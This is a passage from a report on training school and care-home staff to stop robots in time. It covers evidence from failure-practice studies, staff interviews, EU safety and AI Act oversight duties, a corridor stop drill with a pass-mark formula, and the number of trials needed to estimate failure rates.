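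| Helping people find the cause | 64 people, simulated failures | Accuracy of diagnosis | No |
| Contrasting examples | Analysis of 35 papers | Not yet tested | No |
| Practising on failures | 24 students, simulated life support | Noticing the first failure in time | No |

If a manager has one hour for training, staff should spend most of it practising with failures. This practice had the largest effect, and it improved performance on tasks close to those staff have to do. A short explanation at the start would still help, because people need to know where the stop control is and what the robot does when somebody presses it.

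### How long does the training last?

These experiments provide almost no evidence of how long a trained skill lasts. Bahner's students went straight from training to the test, and the 2021 participants had 30 minutes with their robot. None of the studies retested people after a month, a more realistic interval for a teacher or a waiter. People can also forget much sooner, as when one of Horstmann's participants forgot how to switch off NAO during a single session.

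Trainees' experience of failure may need renewing. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an automated aid before it failed, and whether that failure was the first or second they had met. Failures affected people's later behaviour more than periods in which the aid worked. A trainee's caution could therefore wear off during months without a failure, although this laboratory study did not last that long.

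Users also need retraining after a software update, even if they were trained only last week, because the robot may follow new rules, as the shoe-rack robot did.

### What care staff said about training

In *Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes* (2024), Ren, Wong and colleagues spoke to 22 staff at a hospital and four care homes in British Columbia that used a telepresence robot, which relatives steered from home to visit residents. The researchers trained staff in sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, with demonstrations, safety advice and a quiz with prizes.

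One nurse said she had not touched the robot before the training because she was unsure about it. A colleague added, "You don't want to mess it up or something." After the training, she felt "more comfortable", and he said they understood the robot better. A supervisor at another site described a different fear, that relatives would watch staff through the robot and complain about what they saw. She thought the training and a demonstration had dealt with this fear.

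This is encouraging because fear of breaking a robot also kept some people from switching one off in the plea experiments. But the nurses only reported how they felt, and nobody tested what they could do. The interviewees had also played an active part in introducing the robot. A program assistant at one home guessed that 80% of staff there didn't know how it worked.

Several of the problems staff described were organisational. Shifts rotated, so a training session reached only the people on duty that day. The colleagues who knew the robot best were away at weekends and after hours, and a supervisor expected that staff who felt overwhelmed then would "probably not know what to do". A social worker said that nurses and care workers rarely read email during the day and responded better to training in person. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Robots in Long-Term Care Homes* (Wong,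 Hung and colleagues, 2024), a review of 33 studies, reports that staff in other homes also feared making mistakes and had no time to learn.

The studies that Wong and colleagues reviewed suggest reserving time for training, encouraging colleagues to teach each other, writing a manual and setting up a help desk. These are good ways to learn to use a robot, but a help desk that answers by email can't help while the robot is moving. Ren and colleagues describe staff learning to charge the robot, connect it to Wi-Fi and set up visits, but don't mention practising a stop. That may be reasonable for a light robot that a relative drives slowly across a bedroom. A home that bought a heavier robot would need to add stop practice on every shift, including nights.

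### What EU law requires

In the European Union, some training is compulsory whether or not a robot uses AI. The 1989 framework directive on health and safety at work requires employers to train workers when they introduce new equipment or technology, and to repeat the training periodically if necessary. The training must take place during working hours, and workers can't be made to pay for it. In principle, this would answer the care staff's complaint about time.

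Since February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act of 2024 has also required organisations that use AI systems to do their best to ensure that the staff who operate them have enough "AI literacy". For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, Article 26 requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, avoid relying on them too much, override them and stop them safely.

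The high-risk rules may not cover many robots in shared spaces. They would probably cover a robot tutor that marked pupils' work, because the Act lists the evaluation of learning outcomes as high-risk. A robot that carries books down a corridor would be covered only for a different reason, for example if AI were a safety component in a machine that an outside body has to assess.

The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as marking and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. It also proposed dropping the literacy duty on organisations and having governments and the Commission encourage literacy instead. An employer in December 2026 should check the current text of the Act before relying on the original dates or wording.

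Neither law sets a pass mark or a method for testing whether someone is competent to stop a robot, so employers have to decide both. The requirement for authority matters as much as the one for training, since staff who fear a fine may leave a robot running.

### A drill for a school

A school could test its staff with a drill, much as it tests an evacuation plan. Asking them whether they feel ready would not be enough, since the novices in the tunnel study were about as confident as the experts and chose worse interventions. Suppose the school has a wheeled robot that carries books along a corridor. The drill could go like this:

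1. The head teacher tells staff that drills will take place during the term, without saying when or what the robot will do.
2. When no pupils are around, a member of staff does some ordinary work in the corridor, such as sorting books, while the robot passes.
3. A coordinator makes the robot leave its route and head for a cardboard figure. A colleague stands by with a separate stop control in case the trainee doesn't react.
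4. A video camera records the time from the moment the robot leaves its route until the trainee operates a stop control that works. If the first press has no effect, the clock keeps running.
5. The coordinator tells the trainee the result straight away and lets them try again.

Only the first attempt counts towards the school's results, and later attempts are practice, because even one failure can change how people behave, as it did in Bahner's experiment. The school should also vary the fault. For instance, the robot could deliver books to the wrong classroom, to test whether staff notice a mistake that looks like normal work.

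The pass mark comes from rearranging the stopping-distance formula:

pass mark = (free space − safety margin − braking distance) ÷ speed

Suppose the robot travels at 0.5 metres per second, the figure is 1.5 metres away, and the school wants the robot to stop at least 25 centimetres short of it. If the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 12.5 centimetres to stop. The trainee therefore has (1.5 − 0.25 − 0.125) ÷ 0.5 = 2.25 seconds.

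| Speed | Free space | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.5 m | 2.25 s |
| 0.5 m/s | 1 m | 1.25 s |
| 0.25 m/s | 1 m | 2.9 s |

In the middle row, the problem is the robot rather than the staff. Sugimoto's figure for a slow reaction is 1.42 seconds with the control already at hand, so some people would fail however well the school trained them. The school should slow the robot down or widen its path before running the drill. It should also measure the braking distance on its own floor, including any distance the robot travels before it responds to the control.

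### What 20 passes can prove

Suppose 20 members of staff take the drill and all of them pass. It would be tempting to conclude that they will always stop the robot in time, but 20 passes can't establish that. If the true chance of failing is p, the chance that 20 people all pass is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

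p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

The true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. If one of the 20 had failed, the limit would be about 22%. To show that the failure rate is below 5%, the school would need 59 passes with no failures. To show that it is below 1%, the school would need 299.

Repeating the drill would let the school see whether the skill had faded, which the published experiments don't show. The school could drill half of its staff again after one month and the other half after six. However, running the drill three times with the same 20 people would not provide 60 independent results.

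The school could use the same drill to compare two kinds of training by assigning staff to each at random. With ten people in each group, the comparison could detect a difference as large as the one in Bahner's experiment, but would probably miss a smaller one. Suppose 30% of staff fail the drill after a talk and 15% fail after practising with faults. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 120 people in each group. Few schools have that many staff, so several would have to run the same drill, with the same kind of robot and pass mark, and pool their results.
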